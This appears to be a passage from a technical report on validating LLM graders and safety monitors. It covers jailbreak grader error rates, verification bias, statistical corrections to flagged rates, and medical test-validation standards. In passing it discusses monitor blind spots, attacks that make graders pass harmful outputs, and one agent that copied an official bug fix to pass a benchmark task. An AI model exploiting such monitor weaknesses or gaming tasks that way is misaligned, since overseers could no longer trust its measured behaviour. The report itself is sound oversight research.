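| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate tripled from 0.12 to 0.36, and its F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Its twelve extra misses on the same 50 responses are hard to attribute to chance, though WildGuard's five extra misses could be chance. Bulleted lists slightly raised the accuracy of all four graders, so a gold set made up mostly of lists would have slightly overstated their accuracy.

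Nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the graders. Deliberate attacks can cause far more grading errors, and some make a grader pass every harmful response.

#### Changing the attack, the model and the topic

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested graders under the conditions jailbreak researchers use them in. It ran 100 harmful requests from HarmBench through five attack methods on four open-weight models. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

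The paper gives the number of labelled outputs as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and obtained 4,272 more through a labelling company. The paper also describes the labels as fairly balanced, with 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but it has swapped the percentages, and only 22% of the outputs were harmful.

To compare four graders, the researchers selected 2,746 of the outputs so that half were harmful for each combination of attack and model, which means random guessing would be 50% accurate. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for outputs from Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model. Changing the graders' cut-offs would not have solved the problem. On Llama's outputs, another grader, JailJudge, scored a random harmful output higher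 than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The graders' average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests they graded most accurately. Across all requests, the paper gives the average as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Part of the difference is probably selection inflation, because the researchers chose the 41 requests using the same labels that produced the 70%.

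*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that accuracy varied with the topic of the request. A team that checks a grader mostly on topics it handles well could therefore underestimate how often it errs on others.

Much of this evidence comes from small or old graders, and most of it concerns single answers to harmful requests rather than agents' transcripts. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four graders on four benchmarks, one of them about agents' behaviour, and found that none was reliable on all four. Changes in formatting, wording or length sometimes caused errors. Language is a bigger gap, since the studies by Mu and by Hu and colleagues used only English text. A team whose gold set is in English has little basis for assuming that its grader works equally well in other languages.

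### Labelling only what a grader has flagged

The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also depend on how the researchers selected outputs for labelling. They first ran a version of StrongREJECT on every output, and people labelled only the ones it flagged, so nobody looked at the rest. This saved a lot of work, because most attacks fail and one attack method can try 10,000 times per request.

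The labels therefore show how often StrongREJECT's flags were right (22% of the time in this sample) but not how many harmful outputs it missed. This makes it impossible to estimate its sensitivity or the total number of harmful outputs. The other four graders' error rates across all outputs can't be calculated either.

The other graders probably look worse here than they would on all the outputs, because one grader had already misclassified every safe example in the sample. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, and StrongREJECT marks 900 as safe, nearly all of them plain refusals, and flags the other 100. If a second grader gets 99% of the 900 right but only 55% of the flagged outputs, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Earlier reports of high agreement with people may well be correct for ordinary mixtures of outputs. But the flagged outputs matter most for an attack success rate,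 because researchers count them as successes.

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the rest. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a 2023 review, explains that when patients who test positive are more likely to be verified, calculating accuracy only from verified patients overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. If nobody verifies any negatives, the calculated sensitivity is 100% and the specificity is zero, as in the human study for *SchemeArena*.

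A team can check for missed cases by labelling a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed, but a small sample is uninformative when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of the team's 10,000 new transcripts are unsafe. The grader flags about 750, including 90 of the unsafe ones, and passes the other 9,250. The team labels all the flagged transcripts and 200 of those that passed. Only ten of the 9,250 are unsafe, so about 80% of the time the team will find none of them in its sample.

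Finding no unsafe transcripts in a sample of 200 that the grader passed is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or about 138 missed cases. The grader's sensitivity could then be as low as 0.39, although it is really 0.90. Ruling out a sensitivity below 0.80 would take about 1,200 passed transcripts with no unsafe ones among them. Statistical corrections don't make up for having so few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that the usual medical corrections fail when there are few false negatives.

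## How grader error carries into the reported rate of unsafe behaviour

Most published rates of unsafe behaviour are the share of outputs that a grader flagged. A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true rate from that share. But estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a small gold set are rarely precise enough for the corrected rate to be much use.

### Converting flags into a rate

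Suppose the team runs its grader on 1,000 of the new transcripts and it flags 90, or 9%. As in the comparison of graders by Youden's J, the flagged rate depends on the true rate of false claims, π:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of transcripts the grader would flag if all of them were safe. The denominator is Youden's J.

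With the gold set's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 28/30, the corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.933 − 1) / 0.833, or 2.8%. If 28 of the 1,000 transcripts are unsafe, the grader catches about 25 of them and wrongly flags about 65 of the 972 safe ones. That adds up to the 90 transcripts it flagged, and it means nearly three quarters of the flags are false.

The gold set gave no hint of this problem, because the grader flagged 20 of the 50 transcripts and 20 were unsafe. Its two missed cases and two false flags cancelled out. In general, as Lee and colleagues show, the flagged rate equals the true rate at only one value:

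Break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity))

This grader's flagged rate matches the true rate only when 40% of transcripts are unsafe, which is also the unsafe share of the gold set. The flagged rate is too high when unsafe behaviour is rarer than that and too low when it is more common.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, applied the correction and found that it barely changed the reported rate. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a labelled sample, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. The paper attributes the small change to the classifier's high specificity. A better explanation is that the flagged rate happens to be close to the classifier's break-even rate of 25%. If the same classifier had flagged 10% of the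 skills, the corrected rate would have been 5.4%.

Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa. Their formula has the same form, but it converts the share of outputs that passed into the share that are truly good. J is the same under either definition.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The Wilson interval for the specificity of 28/30 runs from 0.79 to 0.98. At 0.98, the corrected rate is about 8%. At 0.91, false flags alone would account for the reported 9%, so the corrected rate is zero. Below 0.91, the formula gives a negative number. The true rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 8%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.90.

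Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often AI recommenders suggest items that are not in a catalogue. On one film dataset, one of the grader's two error rates was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A team that gets a negative rate should treat it as a sign that there are too few labels, and not just round it up to zero and publish it.

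Lee and colleagues give an interval that counts both sources of error, the sample of graded transcripts and the gold set. Its core is the variance

(flagged variance / n + (1 − π)² × specificity variance / safe labels + π² × sensitivity variance / unsafe labels) / J²

where n is the number of graded transcripts and each variance is a rate times one minus itself. The full method also adds an imaginary success and failure to each gold-set count, so that a perfect score on a few examples does not imply certainty. For the running example, the interval goes from zero to 11%.

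Grading more transcripts hardly reduces this uncertainty. If the team ran the grader on all 10,000 and it still flagged 9%, the upper end would fall only from 11.0% to 10.7%, because about 97% of the variance came from the gold set. The ordinary interval around the flagged rate would shrink much more, from 7.4–10.9% to 8.5–9.6%, and a reader could easily mistake the narrower interval for a precise estimate of how often the agent makes false claims.

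Pinterest hit the same limit at a much larger scale. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to label tens of thousands of posts a day for each policy. They report that in many policy areas, daily changes in measured prevalence come less from sampling error than from labelling quality and shifts in the mix of topics. They say that when labelling quality is the limit, a larger sample does not help, and the team has to improve the prompt or bring in human reviewers.

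They also point out that false positives distort the measured rate of rare behaviour more than missed cases do. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable content nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is about three quarters of the measured rate.

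*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, shows that accounting for grader error need not be difficult. It reports corrected rates for its open-ended tests, and its bootstrap resamples the human-labelled examples as well as the models' answers, so the intervals include uncertainty about the grader.

### Which labels to add

The F1 score and the sensitivity depended mainly on the number of unsafe examples, but the safe examples matter more when estimating the rate of a rare behaviour. The variance formula multiplies the uncertainty in sensitivity by π², which is less than a thousandth when π is 2.8%. Nearly all the error in the team's corrected rate therefore comes from its 30 safe labels rather than its 20 unsafe ones. The team would need about 800 safe labels to reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points.

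Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for dividing a labelling budget after a small pilot. In this report's terms, it is approximately

Safe labels / unsafe labels = (1 / flagged rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

Under the rule, the running example needs about eight safe labels for each unsafe one. With 200 labels and 10,000 graded transcripts, that ratio would give a margin of about 4.3 points, compared with 5.7 for an equal split. When unsafe behaviour is rare, a random sample of transcripts is mostly safe, so it comes close to this ratio without planning.

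The number of labels needed depends on the case. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 are needed for an interval narrower than 0.1 in an example where the grader catches 70% of bad answers, passes 90% of good ones and flags 70% of all answers. Their own formula seems to require more, about 360 if the labels are split equally between good and bad answers. The example is also unusually favourable because the corrected failure rate is exactly 100%, so much of the interval lies above 100% and is cut off. If the same grader flagged half the answers, an equal split would require nearly 900 labels.

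A team may only need to show that the rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the team wants to show, with a 5% risk of error, that its agent makes false claims in fewer than 5% of transcripts. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, that limit would correspond to a flagged rate of 10.8%. Because they are estimated from a gold set of 50, the grader has to flag fewer than about 3.5% of transcripts. But a grader with a specificity of 28/30 flags 6.7% of transcripts even when none contains a false claim, so a perfectly honest agent would very likely fail.

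Feng and colleagues call the power lost by estimating the grader's error rates the "Oracle Gap". In their simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs, every practical method did worse than a test that was given the true error rates.

### When the validation was too flattering

The intervals so far assume that the gold set gives an unbiased estimate of the grader's error rates. If the estimate is biased, correcting with it biases the published rate too.

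If a grader raises no false alarms, the true rate of unsafe behaviour is the flagged rate divided by the grader's sensitivity. For a grader that flags 27 of 1,000 transcripts, a sensitivity of 0.90 gives a true rate of 3.0%. But if the 0.90 was inflated because the team chose the prompt on the same examples and they were easier than the new ones, the real sensitivity might be 0.60. The true rate would then be 4.5%, which is 50% higher than the team reported. No confidence interval computed from the gold set would reveal this error, because the same bias shifts the interval's centre.

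An inflated sensitivity makes the model look safer than it is, while an inflated specificity makes it look less safe because the team subtracts too few false flags. If the running example's grader had a specificity of 0.92 on the new transcripts instead of 0.933, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, not 2.8%. Assuming no false alarms is also a strong assumption, because a grader that passes all 30 safe transcripts in a gold set could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 9.5%, enough to account for all 27 flags.

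Low sensitivity is a bigger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If such a grader flagged 10% of interactions with no false flags, about half of the interactions would have failed. The paper concludes that any flagged rate above zero from such a grader is a large undercount, but it did not measure specificity. If the specificity were 0.90, false flags alone could produce the 10%. The paper has better support for its point that a flagged rate near zero is weak evidence of a low failure rate if the grader may miss whole kinds of failure.

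### Comparing two models

Teams often care more about which of two models is safer than about the exact rate. Collot and colleagues showed that a grader with the same error rates on both models shrinks the measured gap between them to J times its true size but keeps its direction. If the error rates differ, the grader may rank the models in the wrong order.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that attacks defeat exactly half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. The published figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is therefore 0.60 for both. A team that corrected the comparison with that shared J would divide the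 14-point gap by 0.60 and report a gap of 23 points, although the true rates are equal.

The example is invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues point to real causes. One group of jailbreak researchers found that their graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of gibberish to a request may also produce nonsensical answers that graders count as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

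When unsafe behaviour is very rare, a tiny difference between a grader's error rates on two models can account for the whole difference in their reported rates. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised 73 flags for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor and 34 for Astra. A false-positive rate 0.07 percentage points higher on the predecessor would account for that gap. If instead the monitor wrongly flagged one safe task in 2,000 for both models, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, and the real improvement would be proportionally larger, from about 46 cases to 7.

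Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a team measures a grader on one model's outputs and uses the result for another to save half the labelling. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two graders read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the right answer. The answer key provided the ground truth. Fiedler used a random third of the questions, about 240 in biology and 430 in mathematics, to measure the graders, and estimated the accuracy gap between the two models on the rest.

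| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | Biology, Mistral Large as grader | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as grader | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
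| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Gemma was actually more accurate, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction widened its lead, with intervals that excluded the truth. This happened because Mistral Large wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction used the 1% rate for both models, so it counted Gemma's extra rejections as real mistakes. It then divided by a J of 0.38, which gave Gemma an estimated accuracy of 24% when the true figure was 77%.

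Using separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong result, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to use. J for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers was 0.09, barely better than guessing. Many safety graders do much better, so a reversal this large may be unusual. The mathematics results are more worrying for ordinary use. J was between 0.40 and 0.67 there, and the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between models that were practically tied.

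Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals, and treating a large difference as a reason not to share labels. The invented example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is zero. The check also needs labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labelling.

### Prediction-powered inference

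The last row of the table uses a different kind of correction. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. A team labels a random sample of the same transcripts that it wants to measure, finds how far the grader's rate is from the human rate on that sample, and subtracts the difference:

Estimated rate = flagged rate on all transcripts − (flagged rate − human rate on the labelled sample)

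Suppose the team labels 200 of the 10,000 new transcripts, chosen at random. People call 6 of them unsafe (3.0%) and the grader flags 19 of the same 200 (9.5%), so the grader's rate is 6.5 percentage points higher. If the grader flagged 9.0% of all the transcripts, the corrected estimate is 9.0 − 6.5, or 2.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader. It starts from the human rate and adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the grader's flagged rate on all transcripts and its flagged rate on the labelled sample. The result is ordinary PPI when λ is 1 and the human rate alone when λ is 0. PPI++ uses the value of λ that should give the smallest error.

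Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the labels are a random sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect grader that is better than guessing, and that the best-tuned PPI++ does at least as well as either. These are results for large samples. Applying their formulas to the running example, with a true rate of 2.8% and 200 random labels among 10,000 graded transcripts, gives these approximate margins of error:

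| Method | Specificity 0.933 | Specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| PPI | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 0.9 |

With the team's actual grader, both simple corrections are worse than using the 200 human labels alone, and PPI++ is slightly better. With a specificity of 0.999, the same grader would be worth several times as many human labels. The margins are rough because 200 transcripts would contain only about six unsafe ones, but the differences between the columns are large.

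Lee and colleagues compare their correction with human labels alone and reach a similar result. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, their formula implies that both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to beat the same number of human labels, even when half the outputs are unsafe. When only 1% are unsafe, both must be about 0.99. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

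Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Their 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. With graders this weak, PPI++ mostly protected the estimate from the grader's errors and added little information.

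### Where the two corrections disagree

Researchers disagree about which correction to use, largely because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because it has smaller variance, but they assume that the labels are a random sample of the data and leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when unsafe outputs are more common in the labelled set than in the data.

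In the running example, the grader flagged 20 of the 50 gold-set transcripts and people called 20 unsafe, so its average error was zero. A team that used those labels for PPI would make no correction and report 9%. Rogan-Gladen gives 2.8% from the same labels, because it uses the two error rates separately and neither depends on how many unsafe transcripts the team put in the gold set.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where positives made up 50% of the data but anywhere from 25% to 75% of the labelled set. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased and PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found Rogan-Gladen more accurate than its own method when the share of positives shifted. Its own method, which relies on a grader's numerical scores, gave estimates that were off by up to 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below one point. The paper still recommends its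 own method when a team controls which examples people label, because that method needs fewer labels.

Rogan-Gladen keeps its advantage only if the grader's error rates are the same on the gold set and the new transcripts. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that teams use the same grader and prompt on both, but they acknowledge that differences in length, style or the type of prompt could violate it. In Fiedler's biology results, the error rates differed between two models that answered identical questions. They would also differ if the gold set had easier cases than the new transcripts. PPI does not need stable error rates if the labels are a random sample of the transcripts being measured, because any new kind of mistake has a fair chance of appearing in that sample.

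A team with only an old gold set therefore has to use Rogan-Gladen and defend the assumption that the error rates measured on that set hold for the new transcripts. A team that can label a random sample of the new transcripts, separately for each model it compares, should use PPI++. The team can sample some transcripts with higher probability than others, as long as it knows the probabilities and reweights for them. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores to oversample content likely to break a policy, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11 without biasing the estimated rate. Choosing transcripts based on earlier labels is harder to correct for. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining graders with human labels assume a sampling plan fixed in advance.

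## What clinical test validation would require

Medical researchers also have to measure imperfect tests against imperfect judgements of the truth, and they have written detailed rules for doing it. When these rules are applied to graders, each transcript is a patient, unsafe behaviour is the disease, and the grader is the test under evaluation. The human label is the reference standard, the best available way to establish whether the disease is present.

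### The main documents

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that every report on a test's accuracy should include. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items for tests that use AI, after consulting more than 240 people.

These lists cover only reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy every item by describing its faults openly. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns readers not to judge a study's design with STARD. Reviewers use a tool called QUADAS for that. With the successor to its 2011 version, described in *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), they first define an ideal accuracy trial for their question, then judge each published estimate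 separately. Separate judgements would suit grader papers, since one study can contain a reasonable estimate of precision and an uninformative estimate of sensitivity, as *SchemeArena* may.

The third document, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), is non-binding advice to companies that want the agency to clear or approve a test.

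### What the rules ask for

Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to state a test's intended use and role, because readers need both to interpret its accuracy. A grader that selects transcripts for human review (triage, in medical terms) mainly needs high sensitivity, since the reviewers will discard its false flags. A grader whose flags go straight into a published rate needs low false-positive and false-negative rates, or at least good measurements of both.

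Authors should also say whether they fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance, since choosing it on the gold set inflates the grader's measured performance. FDA recommends publishing the distribution of scores for people with and without the condition, so readers can see how other thresholds would have performed. It also recommends testing the final version of a device under its final instructions. For a grader, that means testing the finished prompt with the model and settings the team will use.

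The next rule is to test a consecutive or random sample of patients. A consecutive sample includes every eligible patient who arrives in a certain period, so researchers can't leave out the difficult ones. A random sample has the same advantage, and it is easier for a safety team than for a hospital because the team already has all its transcripts. When a disease is rare, researchers sometimes add known cases. FDA warns that it may not be appropriate to combine results from these cases with the others, and a team that adds synthetic examples of deception should likewise report those results separately.

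The reference standard must not depend on the test under evaluation. If the test's result forms part of the standard, the test is partly compared with itself, an error called incorporation bias. Suppose two people label each transcript and the grader's verdict settles any disagreement. If each person is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they disagree on 18% of transcripts, and the grader counts as correct on all of them. A grader with random 50/50 verdicts would match the final labels 59% of the time.

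Labellers who decide for themselves can still be swayed by knowing the grader's verdict, so Bossuyt and colleagues also ask whether the people who applied the reference standard could see the test's results.

FDA objects to a related practice called discrepant resolution, in which researchers recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with the test it is compared against. In FDA's worked example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The new test matches a reference standard on eight of the nine disagreements. If the researchers correct the older test's results for those eight patients, agreement rises to 99.5% and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, when it actually detects 44 of 51. The older test also missed six of the seven patients the new one missed, so nobody rechecked those six. FDA points out that settling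 the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the apparent agreement.

Bossuyt and colleagues ask for the intended sample size and the reasoning behind it. Readers can then see how precise the study could have been and whether it reached its target. A published target also makes it harder for a team to stop labelling as soon as the score looks good.

The results should include the full two-by-two table and a 95% confidence interval for each accuracy figure. The FDA recommends reporting fractions as well as percentages, such as 490/500 alongside 98.0%, and discourages reporting overall agreement alone.

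Validation would also need to account for unclear results. The FDA warns that discarding them will probably bias the estimates, and suggests calculating accuracy twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. *BAITBENCH* left six unclear cases out of its 76% match rate. A similar calculation on all 31 cases, counting those six first as mismatches and then as matches, gives a range of 61% to 81%.

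Finally, a test needs checking outside the place where it was developed. FDA recommends reporting results separately for each site, and the STARD-AI checklist includes an item on how an outside dataset differs from the development data. For a grader, the nearest equivalent is a check by another organisation, with its own transcripts and labellers. This can expose biases that the developers' prompt, examples and labels share.

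### How much design flaws raise apparent accuracy

Two large studies measured what happens when medical researchers break these rules. In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared 218 evaluations of medical tests, and Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, did the same for 487 studies that the earlier analysis had not covered. They compared studies of the same test that did and did not have a particular flaw, using the diagnostic odds ratio as their measure of accuracy:

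Diagnostic odds ratio = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

The ratio is 1 for a test that carries no information and 126 for the running example. The table shows how many times higher the ratio was in studies with each flaw, with 95% intervals.

| Flaw in the medical study | Equivalent for a grader | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patients and a separate control group | Blatant violations and plain refusals | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3), for severe cases and healthy controls |
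| Different reference standards for different patients | Experts label the flagged transcripts and someone else labels the rest | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Patients not taken consecutively | Hand-picked transcripts | — | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Test forms part of the reference standard | Grader settles disagreements between labellers | — | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Threshold chosen after seeing the data | Threshold that best fits the gold set | — | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
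| No blinding | Labellers see the grader's verdicts | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |

For example, a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 has an odds ratio of 16. A flaw that multiplied this ratio by 1.5 would make sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.83, and one that tripled it would make them appear to be 0.87.

The evidence is strongest on the choice of patients. But the figure of 4.9 comes from only five studies, and Rutjes and colleagues found almost no effect (1.1) in studies that had a separate control group and avoided the extremes. Their estimates for incorporation bias, thresholds chosen after the fact and lack of blinding are all compatible with no effect. An earlier review, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), found no evidence on the size of incorporation bias or of the bias from arbitrary thresholds. The estimates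 from Rutjes and colleagues also rely on comparisons between published studies, which may differ in ways other than the flaw.

The odds ratio can also miss real problems, because a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity may leave the ratio almost unchanged (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* found marked differences in sensitivity and specificity between studies with and without a low risk of bias, but no statistically significant difference in odds ratios after adjustment.

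The medical case for blinding and fixed thresholds therefore rests more on logic than on measurement. The evidence from language models is stronger. Hu and Tang measured large selection inflation on small sets, and Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's F1 rose sharply when labellers saw its suggestions. Blinding probably matters more for graders than for many medical tests, because a label that depends on someone's reading of a long transcript is easier to influence than a laboratory result.

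Studies of clinical tests often fall short of medicine's own standards. Only one of the 487 studies had all 13 of the design features that Rutjes and colleagues wanted, and only 17% gave confidence intervals or standard errors. Reporting is still incomplete. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

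### A careful study checked against the rules

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) follows more of these rules than most work on developing graders. Its graders read agents' transcripts for signs of four flaws in a benchmark: answers the agent can find (ground truth access), broken tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. A positive is a transcript that shows a flaw in the benchmark, whether or not the agent misbehaved. The work is otherwise much like safety grading, and the two sometimes overlap. In one transcript, the agent found the official bug fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

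GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran the same prompts and scored transcripts from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a flag. The team developed the prompts on one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested them on another. The team used the threshold of 2 to draw the test sample, so it had set the threshold before anyone labelled that sample.

The test set had new tasks from two benchmarks the team had used in development and tasks from three it had not. One of those three, Tau2, consists of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. GPT-5.4 mistook customers' ordinary answers for leaked information, while Sonnet 4.6 did not. A test set drawn only from the first two benchmarks would probably have missed this fault.

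Mohl and colleagues also calculated sample sizes, aiming for about 100 positives to estimate sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 0.85, that number would put the lower end of the confidence interval near 0.78. They planned to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even with this enriched sample, they found only 62 positives for one flaw and 20 or fewer for each of the others.

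They had labelled a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so they weighted each label by the number of transcripts it represented. In the labelled sample, GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 transcripts with unclear answer formats, or 70%. Weighting lowered its estimated sensitivity to 25%, because the missed cases came from the unflagged group, where one label could represent many transcripts.

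| Flaw and model | Positives in the test sample | F1, development set | F1, test set | Sensitivity, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access, GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0.51 | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) |
| Ground truth access, Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 0.49 | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) |
| Answer format, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.17–0.47) | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) |
| Answer format, Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.37 (0.21–0.52) | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) |
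| Guessing, GPT-5.4 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.74 (0.59–0.86) | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) |
| Guessing, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 0.78 | 0.54 (0.36–0.71) | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) |
| Broken tools, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.27 (0.13–0.41) | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) |
| Broken tools, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 (0.00–0.33) | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) |

The people who labelled the test set could see the graders' output, unlike those who labelled the development set. This is the study's main departure from the clinical rules. Agreement usually falls on held-out data, but a version of kappa that gives extra weight to large disagreements was higher on the test set for seven of the eight combinations of flaw and model. For GPT-5.4 on answer formats, it rose from 0.19 to 0.74.

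The visible output may have biased the labels towards the graders' scores. But the test set also had different benchmarks and an enriched sample. Either could have raised kappa, so the comparison can't show how much the lack of blinding mattered.

The sensitivity estimates are the most vulnerable to bias from reviewers seeing the graders' output. A reviewer who sees that both graders found nothing in a long transcript may read it less carefully, and any flaw that everyone misses makes the graders look more sensitive than they are. The poor results are easier to believe, because seeing the output would normally make reviewers agree with it more often.

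Mohl and colleagues warn against treating their human labels as definitive. Their reviewers often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw, and the labels may contain missed cases because long transcripts full of code are hard to check. Mohl and colleagues also suggest that graders optimised for a particular benchmark might do better than people. Five reviewers divided up the work and settled ambiguous cases together, so there is little basis for estimating how often they would have agreed independently.

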